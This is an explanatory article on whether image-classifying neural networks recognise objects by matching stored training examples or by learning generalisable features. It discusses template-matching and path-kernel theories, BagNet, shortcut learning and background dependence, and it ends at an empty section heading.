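# Do neural image classifiers match stored examples or learn features that generalise?

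## What templates, stored examples and features are

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to a category, such as "cat" or "fire engine". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic. Training on a large collection of labelled pictures sets the adjustable constants in this arithmetic, called weights. A well-trained network can also name objects in photographs it was not trained on, and researchers disagree about how. Some argue that it in effect compares the new picture with patterns kept from training. Others argue that it responds to textures such as fur or brickwork, or that it has learned parts and shapes that identify a cat in almost any picture.

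Suppose a network labels a new photograph "cat". The network's input is a grid of pixels, each represented by three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. From these numbers, the network has computed something that the photograph shares with the cat photographs in its training set. That could be a close resemblance to one training photograph, a fur texture, two pointed ears above a round face, or the sofa in the background. On an ordinary photograph, all of these lead to the same label, so we can learn little from a correct label about which one the network used.

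### Template matching and its failures

A template is a stored pattern that a system compares directly with an input. The comparison is usually a dot product, which multiplies each number in the input by the number in the same place in the template and adds up the results. In *Teaching Computers How to See*, the neuroscientist Kreiman calls template matching the oldest idea about visual object recognition.

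The main weakness of a template is that it can miss a pattern that has shifted. In an image of four pixels in a row, where 1 is bright and 0 is dark, the template (1, 0, 1, 0) scores 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2 on its own pattern. If the pattern shifts by one place, to (0, 1, 0, 1), the score drops to 0, although a person would call both patterns the same stripes. Lighting also causes errors. A copy of the original at half brightness, (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), scores 1, while a uniformly bright strip, (1, 1, 1, 1), scores 2, as much as the perfect match. Dividing each score by the length of the image vector (the square root of the sum of its squared values) fixes the lighting problem. Both the original and the dimmed copy then score about 1.41 and the uniform strip scores 1, but the shifted pattern still scores 0.

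Real objects shift, turn, move closer and pass behind other things, so their images may not match a stored template. One remedy is to bring every image into a standard position, size and orientation before comparing it, but Kreiman notes that the transformations are usually complex and that nobody has a clear account of how the brain would perform them. Another is to store more templates, but Bülthoff, Edelman and Tarr (1994) argue in *How are three-dimensional objects represented in the brain?* that a single object can produce infinitely many images as the viewpoint changes, and simple matching would need a template for each. Even a complete set of templates for one cat would not cover a different cat.

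### Features, prototypes and parts

The alternative is to look for something smaller that can still be detected after these changes. A feature is a property of an image that a system computes and uses, such as an edge, a fur pattern or a wheel. For example, a detector with the weights (1, −1) responds most strongly where a bright pixel is to the left of a dark one. Sliding it along (1, 0, 1, 0) gives 1, −1 and 1, and sliding it along the shifted strip (0, 1, 0, 1) gives −1, 1 and −1. If the system keeps only the maximum, both strips score 1, while the blank bright strip scores 0.

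This tolerance makes the detector lose information. The strip (1, 0, 0, 0), which has one bright pixel and no stripes, also scores 1. Tarr and Vuong, in *Visual Object Recognition*, describe the same trade-off in human vision, using terms from the vision scientists David Marr and Keith Nishihara. Stability lets an observer treat a new bear as a bear, and sensitivity lets the same observer tell an edible papaya from a poisonous fruit that resembles it. Increasing one tends to reduce the other. The detector is also a very small template, which is partly why some mathematical accounts describe whole networks as template matchers.

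In 1959 the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge proposed Pandemonium, a scheme for recognising patterns by their features, named after the "demons" he imagined doing the work. Each feature demon responds to one simple element, such as a vertical stroke or a curve. Each cognitive demon stands for one letter or other pattern and responds more strongly the more of that pattern's features are present. A decision demon then picks the pattern whose cognitive demon responds most strongly. The scheme predicts particular mistakes, such as confusing P with R, because the two letters share most of their strokes.

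In its simplest form, Pandemonium ignores where features are. Tarr and Vuong point out that a face might then be just a jumble of features, and Kreiman makes the same objection using a house with its garage on the roof and its chimney on the floor. Tarr and Vuong still think the idea deserves more credit than it usually gets, provided that the vocabulary of features is rich enough and each object has many of them. With thousands of detailed features, few other objects would contain the right set, however their features were arranged.

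Prototype theories address a different problem, the variety within a category. They assume that people form a single abstract pattern for each category and classify new things by their similarity to it. Exemplar theories assume that people store individual cases and compare new things with those. In the classic experiment, by Michael Posner and Steven Keele in 1968, each category had a prototype pattern of nine dots, and people learned distorted versions made by moving the dots. According to the study's abstract, as reproduced by Psychology Software Tools, people then classified the unseen prototype more easily than other new patterns from the same category. Posner and Keele concluded that people abstract the prototype from the cases they store, but could not tell whether this happens during learning or only when the prototype appears.

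*Recognition-by-Components* (Biederman, 1987) gave the fullest early theory of recognition by parts. It proposed that the visual system breaks objects into simple volumes called geons, such as blocks, cylinders, wedges and cones, of which there are at most about 36 kinds. The visual system first extracts edges, producing something like a line drawing. It then picks out edge properties that seldom change with viewpoint, such as whether lines are straight, parallel or symmetrical, and divides the object where its outline turns sharply inward. The edge properties identify the geon in each region, and the arrangement of geons is matched against memory. Arrangement matters as much as the parts, since moving a curved handle from the side of a cylinder to the top turns a cup into a pail. Biederman compared geons to the roughly 44 speech sounds from which all English words are built.

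The theory explains why a person can recognise a chair that has lost a leg, or a design of chair they have never seen. It gives colour and texture a secondary role, though Biederman listed exceptions. He conjectured that people recognise water, sand and snow mainly by their surface, and he thought that the description of a hairbrush or a typewriter keyboard needs a patch of texture as well as volumes. Kreiman doubts the premise that parts are easier to recognise than whole objects, and points out that few people have turned such theories into working programs.

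### Stored views in human vision

Stored patterns did not disappear from psychology when simple templates fell out of favour. Bülthoff and colleagues showed people computer-generated objects from controlled viewpoints and found that recognition depended consistently on viewpoint and worked best from familiar ones. Turning an object in depth did more harm than distorting its two-dimensional image. To explain this they turned to models that store several views of an object and interpolate between them. One such model adds up bell-shaped responses centred on the stored views:

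f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ · exp(−‖x − vᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Here x is the measurements of the new image, vᵢ is a stored view, wᵢ is its weight, and σ is how far the response extends from a stored view. If f(x) passes a threshold, the model classifies the image as showing the object. Simulations with models based on stored views reproduced many of the human results. *View-dependent object recognition by monkeys*, by Logothetis, Pauls and colleagues, also cites evidence that people may store fairly few flat views and interpolate between them.

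The effect also occurs with everyday objects. *Viewpoint dependence and scene context effects generalize to depth rotated three-dimensional objects* (Kallmayer, Võ and Draschkow, 2023) notes that people are worse at recognising a cup from below, though a meaningful scene around the object reduces the difficulty. It is less certain how far this counts against geons, because Bülthoff and colleagues used unfamiliar objects that shared similar parts in different arrangements. Distinguishing these is closer to telling two breeds of dog apart than to telling a dog from a chair, and Biederman's theory mainly concerns the latter. Still, if people rely on stored views for some tasks, evidence of stored examples in a network would not by itself show that the network's vision differs from theirs.

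### How a network turns pixels into a label

A convolutional neural network, or CNN, repeats the operation of the four-pixel example on a large scale. It slides small detectors, called filters, across the image and keeps the strongest responses. AlexNet, the CNN that transformed computer vision in 2012, takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Its first layer has 96 filters, each a grid of weights 11 pixels on a side. The network takes the dot product of each filter with the image at regularly spaced positions, which produces 96 maps of 55 by 55 responses. It sets negative responses to zero and then, in a step called max-pooling, keeps the largest response in each small neighbourhood. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, describes a convolutional layer as a projection, in effect a dot product, that is "restricted and shared" because each filter covers only a small region and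 uses the same weights at every position.

The second layer applies its filters to the maps from the first, so its units respond to combinations of simpler features over a wider area. AlexNet has five such layers. Two more layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before it, reduce the result to 4,096 numbers. These numbers are the image's embedding, the network's representation of the image just before it picks a label. Each of the 1,000 categories has its own 4,096 weights, and its score is the dot product of those weights with the embedding, plus a constant. The network picks the category with the highest score.

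*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT, which first cuts an image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16, each holding 768 numbers. The network multiplies each patch by a matrix of learned weights to get a patch embedding, then adds a list of numbers that marks the patch's position. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, in which an operation called self-attention updates each one using information from all the others. An extra "classification token" goes through the layers with them. Its final state is the embedding of the whole image, and a last set of weights turns it into category scores.

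A CNN's design guarantees that a filter works the same way everywhere in the image and that early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. A ViT has to learn almost all spatial relations between patches from data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs trained on about 1.3 million images scored a few percentage points below comparable CNNs, but matched or beat the best CNNs after training on 14 million to 300 million images.

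### Training, test sets and ImageNet

Both designs usually start with random weights. For each labelled training image, or small batch of images, the procedure measures the error E between the network's scores and the correct label, and uses the chain rule of calculus to work out how E would change with each weight w. It then changes w to w − ε·∂E/∂w, where ε is a small step size. After many passes through the training set, the classifier needs only its weights, not the photographs, though the weights may still contain traces of individual photographs. A classifier has memorised a training image if it gets that image right only because the image was in the training set. The smallest ViT that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe has 86 million weights, about 66 for every image in a training set of 1.3 million, so the number of weights does not rule out memorisation.

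To check that a network has done more than memorise, researchers measure its accuracy on a test set, which contains images they keep out of training. A system that can only look up exact copies will fail this test, but one that compares new images with similar stored ones can do well, because the test images usually come from the same source as the training images and resemble them.

The most influential source has been ImageNet, a repository of labelled photographs that had about 32,000 categories by autumn 2011. But researchers who say they trained a network "on ImageNet" usually mean the benchmark from a 2012 competition, which has 1,000 categories and about 1.3 million training images. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), 118 of those categories are dog breeds, while only three describe people: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. This selection probably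 rewards attention to fine detail, such as coat markings, more than everyday vision would.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) also compared networks with people. It estimated the error of a trained human annotator at 5.1%, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet, a leading CNN of the time, on the same images. An answer counted as correct if the right category was among five guesses. A second annotator had an error of 12.0%, and the organisers concluded that people need considerable practice to compete. Within a year, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported the first network to beat the 5.1% figure, but cautioned that this did not show machines to be better than people at recognising objects in general. Many of the human errors came from confusing similar breeds and species or from not knowing that a category was on the list, and these errors reveal little about the ability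 to see what an object is.

A harder test uses out-of-distribution images, which differ systematically from the training data. For a network trained on photographs, these could be pencil sketches or photographs taken in fog. A feature is generalisable if it still indicates the right category in such images.

### Two questions that often merge

Whether a network keeps individual examples does not determine whether what it computes carries over to unfamiliar images. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, keeps its training images, or representations of them, as stored examples and labels a new image by the labels of the most similar ones. If it compares raw pixels, a small shift in the image can ruin the match. But if it compares embeddings that register ears and whiskers wherever they appear, it can recognise cats in pictures quite unlike the ones it stores, even though it still keeps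 every example.

A network can also fail to generalise without storing examples. A network that answered "cow" whenever a picture showed green pasture would need no memory of any particular cow, but it would fail on a cow standing on a beach. A feature like pasture, which predicts the label in the training data but does not define the category, is called a shortcut.

Van Maldegem, van de Ven and colleagues (2025), in *Replicating Posner & Keele (1968) with Standard Convolutional Neural Networks*, repeated the dot-pattern experiment with three CNNs to examine what they store. They took networks already trained on ImageNet, trained them further on four distorted patterns from each of three categories, and tested them on those patterns, the unseen prototypes and new distortions. People in 1968 had classified the old patterns and the prototypes about equally well. None of the networks did, though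 two classified the prototypes more accurately than the new distortions. Van Maldegem and colleagues suggest that a mixture of prototype and exemplar theories may describe the networks best. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two theories, because a prototype lies close to all the patterns made from it, so a system that only added up its similarity to stored examples would also do well on prototypes.

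Researchers describe what image classifiers compute in three main ways. On the template-matching view, a classifier labels an image by comparing it, directly or after some transformation, with patterns stored during training. On the local-feature view, a network adds up evidence from small regions, much of it texture, and largely ignores how the regions fit together. On the parts-and-objects view, successive layers build up reusable parts, such as ears and wheels, and combine them into representations of objects that still work in new settings. These views partly overlap, since even a wheel detector compares its input with a stored pattern.

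## The view that networks match templates

The claim that image classifiers match templates began as an informal description of what their layers do. Mathematicians and computer scientists have since made it more precise. A 2018 paper showed that each category score can be written as a dot product between the image and a template, plus a constant, and a 2020 paper showed that a trained network's output can be written as a sum of similarities to its training images. Both results hold under their stated assumptions, but neither alone shows how a classifier will behave on an unfamiliar image.

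### Layers of prototype matching

*On the Role of Shape Prototypes in Hierarchical Models of Vision* (Thomure, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2013) describes a family of networks, including CNNs, as "multiple layers of prototype matching" with pooling between them. In this description, each filter is a small template, perhaps for an edge in the first layer and an arrangement of edges in the second.

Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, similarly suggest that a network's weights form a "dictionary of templates". They infer that networks can store a huge variety of image patterns and interpolate between them, but cannot go far beyond the patterns in their training data. They find the final layers harder to interpret, but think it plausible that these layers classify images using the templates in lower layers. The comparison with templates is also weaker for the higher layers of residual networks (ResNets).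 In these networks, extra connections add a layer's input to its output, so the next layer receives more than a list of match scores.

Thomure and colleagues also tested how much the stored patterns matter. They built a network with 4,075 second-layer prototypes and trained a simple classifier on its outputs. One version used prototypes copied from image patches, and the other used prototypes filled with random numbers. The network had to tell cars from aeroplanes, or one face from another, in computer-generated pictures where the object's position, size and rotation varied. The two versions performed almost identically, even with only ten prototypes. The patches that best matched the copied prototypes showed recognisable pieces of faces, while those that best matched the random ones had no obvious shape in common.

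In the random version, only the final classifier had learned anything from the images. A network can therefore match patterns at every layer without storing recognisable pieces of its training images. The experiment used two-way classification and a much smaller network than AlexNet, so learned patterns may matter more in harder tasks.

### A template for every input

In *Mad Max*, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) expressed the template view mathematically for whole networks. Their result applies to networks made of piecewise-linear units, such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU) used in AlexNet, which sets negative responses to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

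Consider a network with one layer of ReLUs:

f(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + c₁) + c₂

Here x is the image as a list of numbers, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and c₁ and c₂ are constants, which engineers call biases. For any particular image, each ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. We can record this in a matrix D[x] that has a 1 on its diagonal for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Multiplying by D[x] then has the same effect as applying the ReLUs, so

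f(x) = W₂D[x](W₁x + c₁) + c₂ = A[x]x + b[x]

where A[x] = W₂D[x]W₁ and b[x] = W₂D[x]c₁ + c₂. Each row of A[x] has as many numbers as the image and belongs to one category. The category's score is the dot product of that row with the image, plus a constant, so the row fits the definition of a template except that it depends on the image.

More layers only add more matrices to the product. A convolution is a matrix multiplication in which many entries are equal or zero, and max-pooling acts as a matrix that picks out the largest responses. The formula is therefore exact for CNNs and ResNets that use these operations. It is not exact for a standard ViT, because self-attention multiplies together quantities that each depend on the image. A piecewise-linear network can still approximate such functions.

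All images that switch the same units on and off share the same templates. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) explains that these groups divide the space of possible images into convex polytopes, which are regions with flat sides. Each region corresponds to one on-off pattern, and a layer of 4,096 ReLUs, like those near the end of AlexNet, has up to 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ patterns, a number with more than 1,200 digits. The network assembles each template from its weights when an image arrives, rather than storing a list of them.

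A network with two inputs and two ReLUs shows what this means in practice:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

For the input (3, 1), the first unit receives 2 and the second receives −2, so only the first is on. The template is (1, −1) and the score is 3 − 1 = 2. For (1, 3), only the second unit is on, the template is (−1, 1), and the score is again 2. Using the first template on the second input would give −2. No single template, even with a constant added, can match the network on both inputs and at their midpoint, (2, 2), because a template that gives 2 for both inputs must also give 2 at the midpoint, where the network gives 0.

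We can describe this network as choosing between two templates or as measuring the contrast between two pixels, regardless of which is brighter. Both descriptions are correct, but the second makes it easier to see that the network will give the right contrast for any pair of pixel values, including pairs far from any it was trained on.

The template for a category is also the gradient of its score with respect to the image. It gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Researchers were already plotting such gradients, called saliency maps, to see which pixels a network responds to. Balestriero and Baraniuk proved that for piecewise-linear networks these maps are exactly the templates in the formula. Some of their plots faintly resemble the object in the image, but they concede that the templates can look incoherent.

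The constant b[x] can matter as much as the template. Balestriero and Baraniuk trained a CNN on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. When they trained it without biases or batch normalisation, a common procedure that rescales the values inside a network, it classified 76.0% of test images correctly using templates alone. With both included, accuracy rose to 80.6%, but it fell to 34.6% when they dropped b[x] from the final scores. Templates alone can therefore produce a reasonably good classifier, but the more accurate network also relied on b[x].

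### When the template is the training image

None of this yet connects the templates to individual training images. Balestriero and Baraniuk make that connection for an idealised network with enough capacity to give every training image whatever templates suit it best. They assume that every image vector has length 1, that a constant α limits the total size of an image's templates, and that training finds the best possible solution under the standard classification loss. With C categories, the templates for a training image xₙ are then:

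- for the correct category, √((C − 1)α/C) · xₙ
- for every other category, −√(α/(C(C − 1))) · xₙ

The correct template is a copy of the training image xₙ because, among all vectors of a given length, the one pointing in the same direction as xₙ has the largest dot product with it. The other templates are fainter negatives of the image. With ten categories and α = 1, the correct category scores about 0.95 and each of the others about −0.11.

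Real networks only partly resemble this ideal. In a test on handwritten digits, the larger of two CNNs matched the predicted pattern more closely. Its templates for wrong categories pointed more nearly opposite to the template for the correct one. But a real network uses the same weights for every image, so its templates for one image are not independent of its templates for another. Balestriero and Baraniuk also found that a penalty pushing the final layer's category weights towards right angles to one another improved accuracy on test images, which suggests that the idealised solution is not the best for generalising.

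The proposition also concerns only the templates used on the training images. A new image may fall in another region and get different templates. By the same reasoning about dot products, the ideal template for a new cat photograph would be that photograph itself, which the network could not have stored. The result therefore describes how a network could memorise its training set, but does not show that the network recognises new images by comparing them with training images.

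### The path kernel

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, connected networks to stored examples more directly. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and a kernel machine makes predictions by adding up a new input's similarities to the training examples, each multiplied by a weight. The stored-view model of human vision, with its bell-shaped responses, has this form.

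Simple linear models show how a network's weights might contain examples. Suppose training starts from zero weights, adds half of the image (1, 0) and subtracts half of the image (0, 1). The resulting weights are (0.5, −0.5), and a new image (3, 1) scores 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. We get the same score by taking the dot product of the new image with each training image, which gives 3 and 1, and computing 0.5 · 3 − 0.5 · 1 = 1. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) explains that, in linear models generally, the comparison with training examples is explicit in the second calculation and only implicit in the first.

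Domingos extended this idea to any model trained by gradient descent, the method of small weight changes used to train image classifiers. Let ∇f(x) be the list of rates at which the output for image x changes with each weight. A small training step on image xᵢ changes the weights in proportion to ∇f(xᵢ), so it changes the output for another image x in proportion to the dot product ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ). If the two lists are similar, training on xᵢ also changes the output for x, and if they are at right angles, it has no immediate effect.

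Adding up these effects over the whole of training gives

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b, where K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ) dt

K is called the path kernel because the integral follows the path of the weights during training. The term b is the output before training, and aᵢ reflects how strongly the error on xᵢ pushed the output up or down. The formula is exact only in the limit of infinitely small training steps.

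Domingos concluded that a network's weights are effectively a "superposition of the training examples". He argued that this casts doubt on the common belief that deep learning discovers new representations, since the gradients come from a function whose form the designer fixed in advance. He also thought it explained why accuracy can drop quickly as images move away from the nearest training example. But he pointed out that inputs far apart in ordinary distance can be close in gradient space. The peaks of a sine wave, for instance, have similar gradients however far apart they are. A cat photograph and a cat sketch could in principle be close in the same way, which would let a network match the sketch to the photograph despite their different pixels.

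### Critics and exact versions

The main objection is that aᵢ and b depend on the new image x, as Domingos noted, whereas in an ordinary kernel machine they are fixed once training ends. If they can vary with x, a sum of this form can represent any function. For any function g and any m training examples with nonzero similarity to x, setting aᵢ = g(x) / (m · K(x, xᵢ)) makes the sum equal g(x). Domingos's weights are not arbitrary in this way, because training determines them, but the content of his theorem lies in how training does so rather than in the form of the sum.

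Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, found the dependence of aᵢ on x hard to interpret and suggested stopping one step earlier in the proof:

f(x) = f₀(x) − (1/N) Σᵢ ∫ Lᵢ′(t) · Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

Here f₀ is the untrained network, N is the number of training images, Lᵢ′(t) is the rate at which the error on training image i changes with the network's output at time t, and Kₜ is the dot product of the gradients at that time. Now the error term does not depend on x. At each moment, the rate at which training changes the network's output is exactly a kernel machine, but its similarity measure, Kₜ, changes with the weights.

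Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, remove the need for infinitely small steps. They hold the training images' gradients fixed during each step, as real training does, and average the new image's gradient along the line between the old and new weights. The trained network then exactly equals a sum of kernel machines, one for each step, provided that the untrained network gives the same output for every image. Setting the last layer's weights to zero at the start ensures this. For classifiers trained with cross-entropy loss, they also combine the sum into a single kernel machine whose weights do not depend on the new image.

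Bell and colleagues checked the formula on a small network trained to separate three clusters of 1,000 points each. The formula reproduced the network's outputs to within the computer's rounding error. For a CNN trained on handwritten digits, they needed 200 intermediate points per training step to get a close match. The single-point approximation in earlier work was visibly inaccurate.

The exact kernel did not simply measure closeness. On the three clusters, a training point's contribution was not proportional to its distance from the new point, and predictions stayed confident far from all the training data, whereas the bell-shaped similarities of the stored-view model fade to zero with distance. Bell and colleagues concluded that the network mostly learns a transformation of the input space from a broad mass of data, after which the final decision is almost trivial. This is close to saying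 that the network learns features, even though the conclusion comes from a formula made of comparisons with training examples.

Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extended these formulas to the most common training methods, which use random batches of images and adjust the step size during training. The extended formulas describe the network's average output over the random choices, with an error that shrinks with the step size, but their assumptions exclude ReLU networks. Guo, He and Morel interpret training as a kind of memory in feature space, but add that real networks clearly outperform kernel machines whose similarity measure stays fixed. *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that the original path kernel also omits how curvature changes each training example's contribution,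 and develops a version that includes it.

### What "matching" still rules out

If the template can change with every image, any score can be a template match. For any function f and any nonzero image x, the template f(x) · x / ‖x‖², where ‖x‖ is the length of the image vector, has a dot product with x equal to f(x). A program that counted ears and whiskers would fit this description as well as one that looked up photographs. Balestriero and Baraniuk study more restricted networks, in which all images in a region share a template. But they also prove that networks of this kind, if large enough, can approximate any continuous function, so sharing templates does not rule out a classifier based on parts.

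A learned similarity measure creates the same difficulty. If a network treats two pictures as similar because both contain wheels, then matching a new picture to stored ones also detects wheels.

In a practical example, Courtois and colleagues trained a U-Net, a CNN that outputs an image, to fill in a shape when given its outline. A simple rule solves the task: moving along a row of pixels, switch between outside and inside at every boundary pixel. The U-Net was almost 100% accurate on shapes like those in its training set, but it failed on shapes that were too different. On one complicated shape, its answer and the correct one overlapped on only 51% of their combined area.

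They then tried a one-dimensional version with a small network designed around the two-ReLU function above. For inputs of 0 or 1, that function gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same, so a chain of such units can track whether the number of boundary pixels so far is odd or even. They trained the network on rows of 128 pixels with 10 boundary pixels, then tested it on rows with 20. Its error was about 10⁻⁷, so it had learned a rule that generalised beyond its training data. But when they enlarged one of the filters, the network didn't learn the rule at all, and a version with many more weights had an error of about 10⁻² on the rows with 20 boundary pixels.

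Domingos's account is meant to cover both the U-Net, which failed on unfamiliar shapes, and the small network, which did not. We therefore cannot use it alone to predict which networks will generalise. To be testable, the template view must be more specific about what a network stores and how it measures similarity. In a strong version, a network would store patterns tied to particular training images and compare new images with them using a measure that we can specify before the test.

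### Predictions that could fail

If that strong version is right, accuracy should fall as images move away from the stored examples, even when the parts that define the object remain visible. Yuille and Liu give an example that seems to fit. A network for locating objects scored a perfect 1.0 on finding a computer-generated sofa seen from one side with the camera raised by 30 degrees, but only 0.1 with the camera raised by 60 degrees. They suggest that the training photographs may have favoured certain viewpoints.

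But a network that detects parts could fail here too, since a high camera changes how the sofa's front and legs look and may hide some of them. A better test would keep the parts easy to see while making the whole image unlike anything in the training set, which is hard to guarantee when that set comes from much of the web. Researchers also have to choose how to measure distance from the training images before they see which images the network gets wrong. Otherwise, they can always find a measure that puts the failures far away.

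The path kernel could serve as such a measure, because computing it does not require the new image's correct label. Guo and colleagues report that, in simple experiments, a mismatch between the gradients of training and test inputs signals when a network will fail on out-of-distribution data. This result supports the idea that gradient similarity matters, but a network that had learned generalisable features could show the same pattern, because those features would help determine which gradients are similar.

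The strong version also implies that removing particular training images should reduce accuracy on particular new ones. The extreme case is a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses only the closest example, where removing a training image can change the answer only if it is that example. If a network instead learns its features from thousands of images, removing a few should have little effect on how it classifies most new images.

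The kernel formulas alone cannot settle this. Each training image has its own term in the sum, but deleting that term does not show what would have happened without the image, because training without it would have changed the path of the weights and therefore all the other terms. Researchers have to retrain the network without the image, or estimate the result of doing so, as they do in experiments on memorised images. They also need to compare any drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of randomly chosen images from the same category, since having fewer examples of that category could itself lower accuracy.

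## The view that networks learn local surface features

According to the local-feature view, networks generalise to new photographs, but by using features that are small, superficial or accidental. A feature can have one of these faults without the others. An eye is small but indicates an animal in almost any picture, while green pasture can fill most of a photograph and still be only a shortcut to "cow". Most of the evidence for the view supports only one of the three criticisms.

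### Recognition from small patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019), Brendel and Bethge tested how well a network can classify images using only small features. They adapted an older method, the bag of features, which counts how often certain local patterns occur in an image and ignores where they are, much as a program might sort documents by counting words.

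Their network, BagNet, is a 50-layer ResNet with a restriction. Brendel and Bethge replaced many of its 3-by-3 filters with filters that cover a single position, so that each unit in the last convolutional layer depends on only a small square patch of the image. The network computes 2,048 features from each patch and takes their dot product with a set of weights for each category, which gives the patch's score for that category. It then averages the scores over all patches:

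s_c = (1/P) Σₚ w_c · h(xₚ)

Here s_c is the image's score for category c, P the number of patches, h(xₚ) the features of patch p, and w_c the category's weights. The average is the same whatever order the patches come in, so BagNet's score doesn't depend on how they fit together. Suppose each wheel adds 3 to the total for "bicycle" and a frame adds 1. A normal bicycle then gets 7, while five loose wheels get 15.

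BagNet still did well on ImageNet. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, each about 0.6% of the image, its five best guesses included the right category for 80.5% of test images, about as good as AlexNet. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, each about 2% of the image, the figure was 87.6%.

Because BagNet scores each patch separately, Brendel and Bethge could see which patches mattered. Some showed parts of the object, such as a flamingo's beak, but others showed incidental features of the photographs. BagNet often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. It identified book jackets by their lettering, so it mistook a miniskirt for a book jacket when the picture contained prominent letters.

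Standard networks resemble BagNet to different degrees. Brendel and Bethge compared it with VGG-16, a widely used 16-layer CNN. The correlation between the two networks' category scores was 0.70 when BagNet used 9×9-pixel patches, 0.79 with 17×17 and 0.88 with 33×33. They also scrambled images with an algorithm that roughly preserves local features but not their positions. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found the scrambled images much harder. The algorithm does not work for ResNets, so this result may not apply to them.

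Brendel and Bethge also tested whether distant parts of an image affect each other's contribution to the classification. They blanked out several separate patches, first one at a time and then all together. In BagNet, the effect of blanking them all is exactly the sum of the separate effects. The same was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than about 30 pixels apart, but less so of deeper and more accurate networks. Those networks also lost less confidence when the patches that mattered most to BagNet were hidden. The resemblance to BagNet is therefore strongest for VGG-16, a design that was already several years old in 2019.

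### Shortcuts

A network can also use a shortcut, a feature that has nothing to do with the object. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) points out that an ordinary test set does not reveal a shortcut, because the shortcut works on images from the same source as the training data and fails only on out-of-distribution images.

Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a small network that learned to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to classify them by location. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training images, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in those images favoured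 shape, the rule people expect, over location or pixel count. They add that a CNN's design would have prevented the location shortcut, so what a network learns depends on its architecture as well as its data.

Shortcuts also occur in practice. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than others. Animals also take shortcuts. Researchers found that rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour were smelling the paint.

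### Animals and objects on unusual backgrounds

The best-known shortcut is the background. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed that a commercial image-labelling service recognised cows in a pasture but missed cows on a beach or labelled them poorly. To measure the problem, they trained a CNN on photographs from camera traps (fixed cameras that animals trigger) at ten locations in the American Southwest. Its error was 19% on photographs taken at those locations on other days and 41% on photographs from nine new locations.

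When Beery and colleagues cropped the images to the animal, the error fell to 8% at familiar locations and 20% at new ones. Much of the difficulty therefore came from the rest of the scene, but the error was still more than twice as high at new locations. The crops included some background, and lighting and camera angle also varied between locations. Beery and colleagues suspected that networks rely on rote pattern matching, which would fit the template view. But a network that had learned general features of the wrong things, such as local shrubs, would fail in the same way.

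In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of the background by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. They grouped the images into nine broad categories, such as dog, bird and vehicle. Networks trained on ImageNet scored 6 to 14 percentage points lower when the new background came from a random category than when it came from the object's own category. Both sets of images were cut and pasted in the same way, so the difference is due to what the background shows.

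Xiao and colleagues also found that, for 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a network name the background's category. This is a worst case, because they searched through many backgrounds to find one that worked. A network classified about 35% of test images correctly in their original form but incorrectly when the object was on a random background. Some of those errors probably came from the pasting itself, because even a new background from the right category lowered accuracy considerably.

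Newer networks still depend on backgrounds. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 networks, including CNNs, ViTs and vision-language models, which learn from images together with text. They pasted objects onto 1,137 backgrounds from which they had erased the original object, and measured how foreign each new object was to the scene. For this they used the final-layer weights that classifiers assign to each category. If uᵢ is the list of weights for the new object's category and uⱼ the list for the original's, the distance is

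Dᵢⱼ = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖)

They rescaled these distances and averaged them over ten classifiers. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 percentage points from the least to the most foreign pairs. It fell in all 35 networks, including the vision-language model CLIP.

The object still mattered most. Accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower with the object on a plain background or on noise than on the original photographs. With only the background, six representative networks averaged 13.3%, far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 categories but far below their normal accuracy. The steady decline also depends on how one measures distance. The curve looked different when Bersch and colleagues ranked the pairs by the categories' positions in WordNet, a database of word meanings. On some backgrounds, more often scenes of human life than of nature, accuracy rose as the object became more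 foreign.

### A noise pattern or a single pixel

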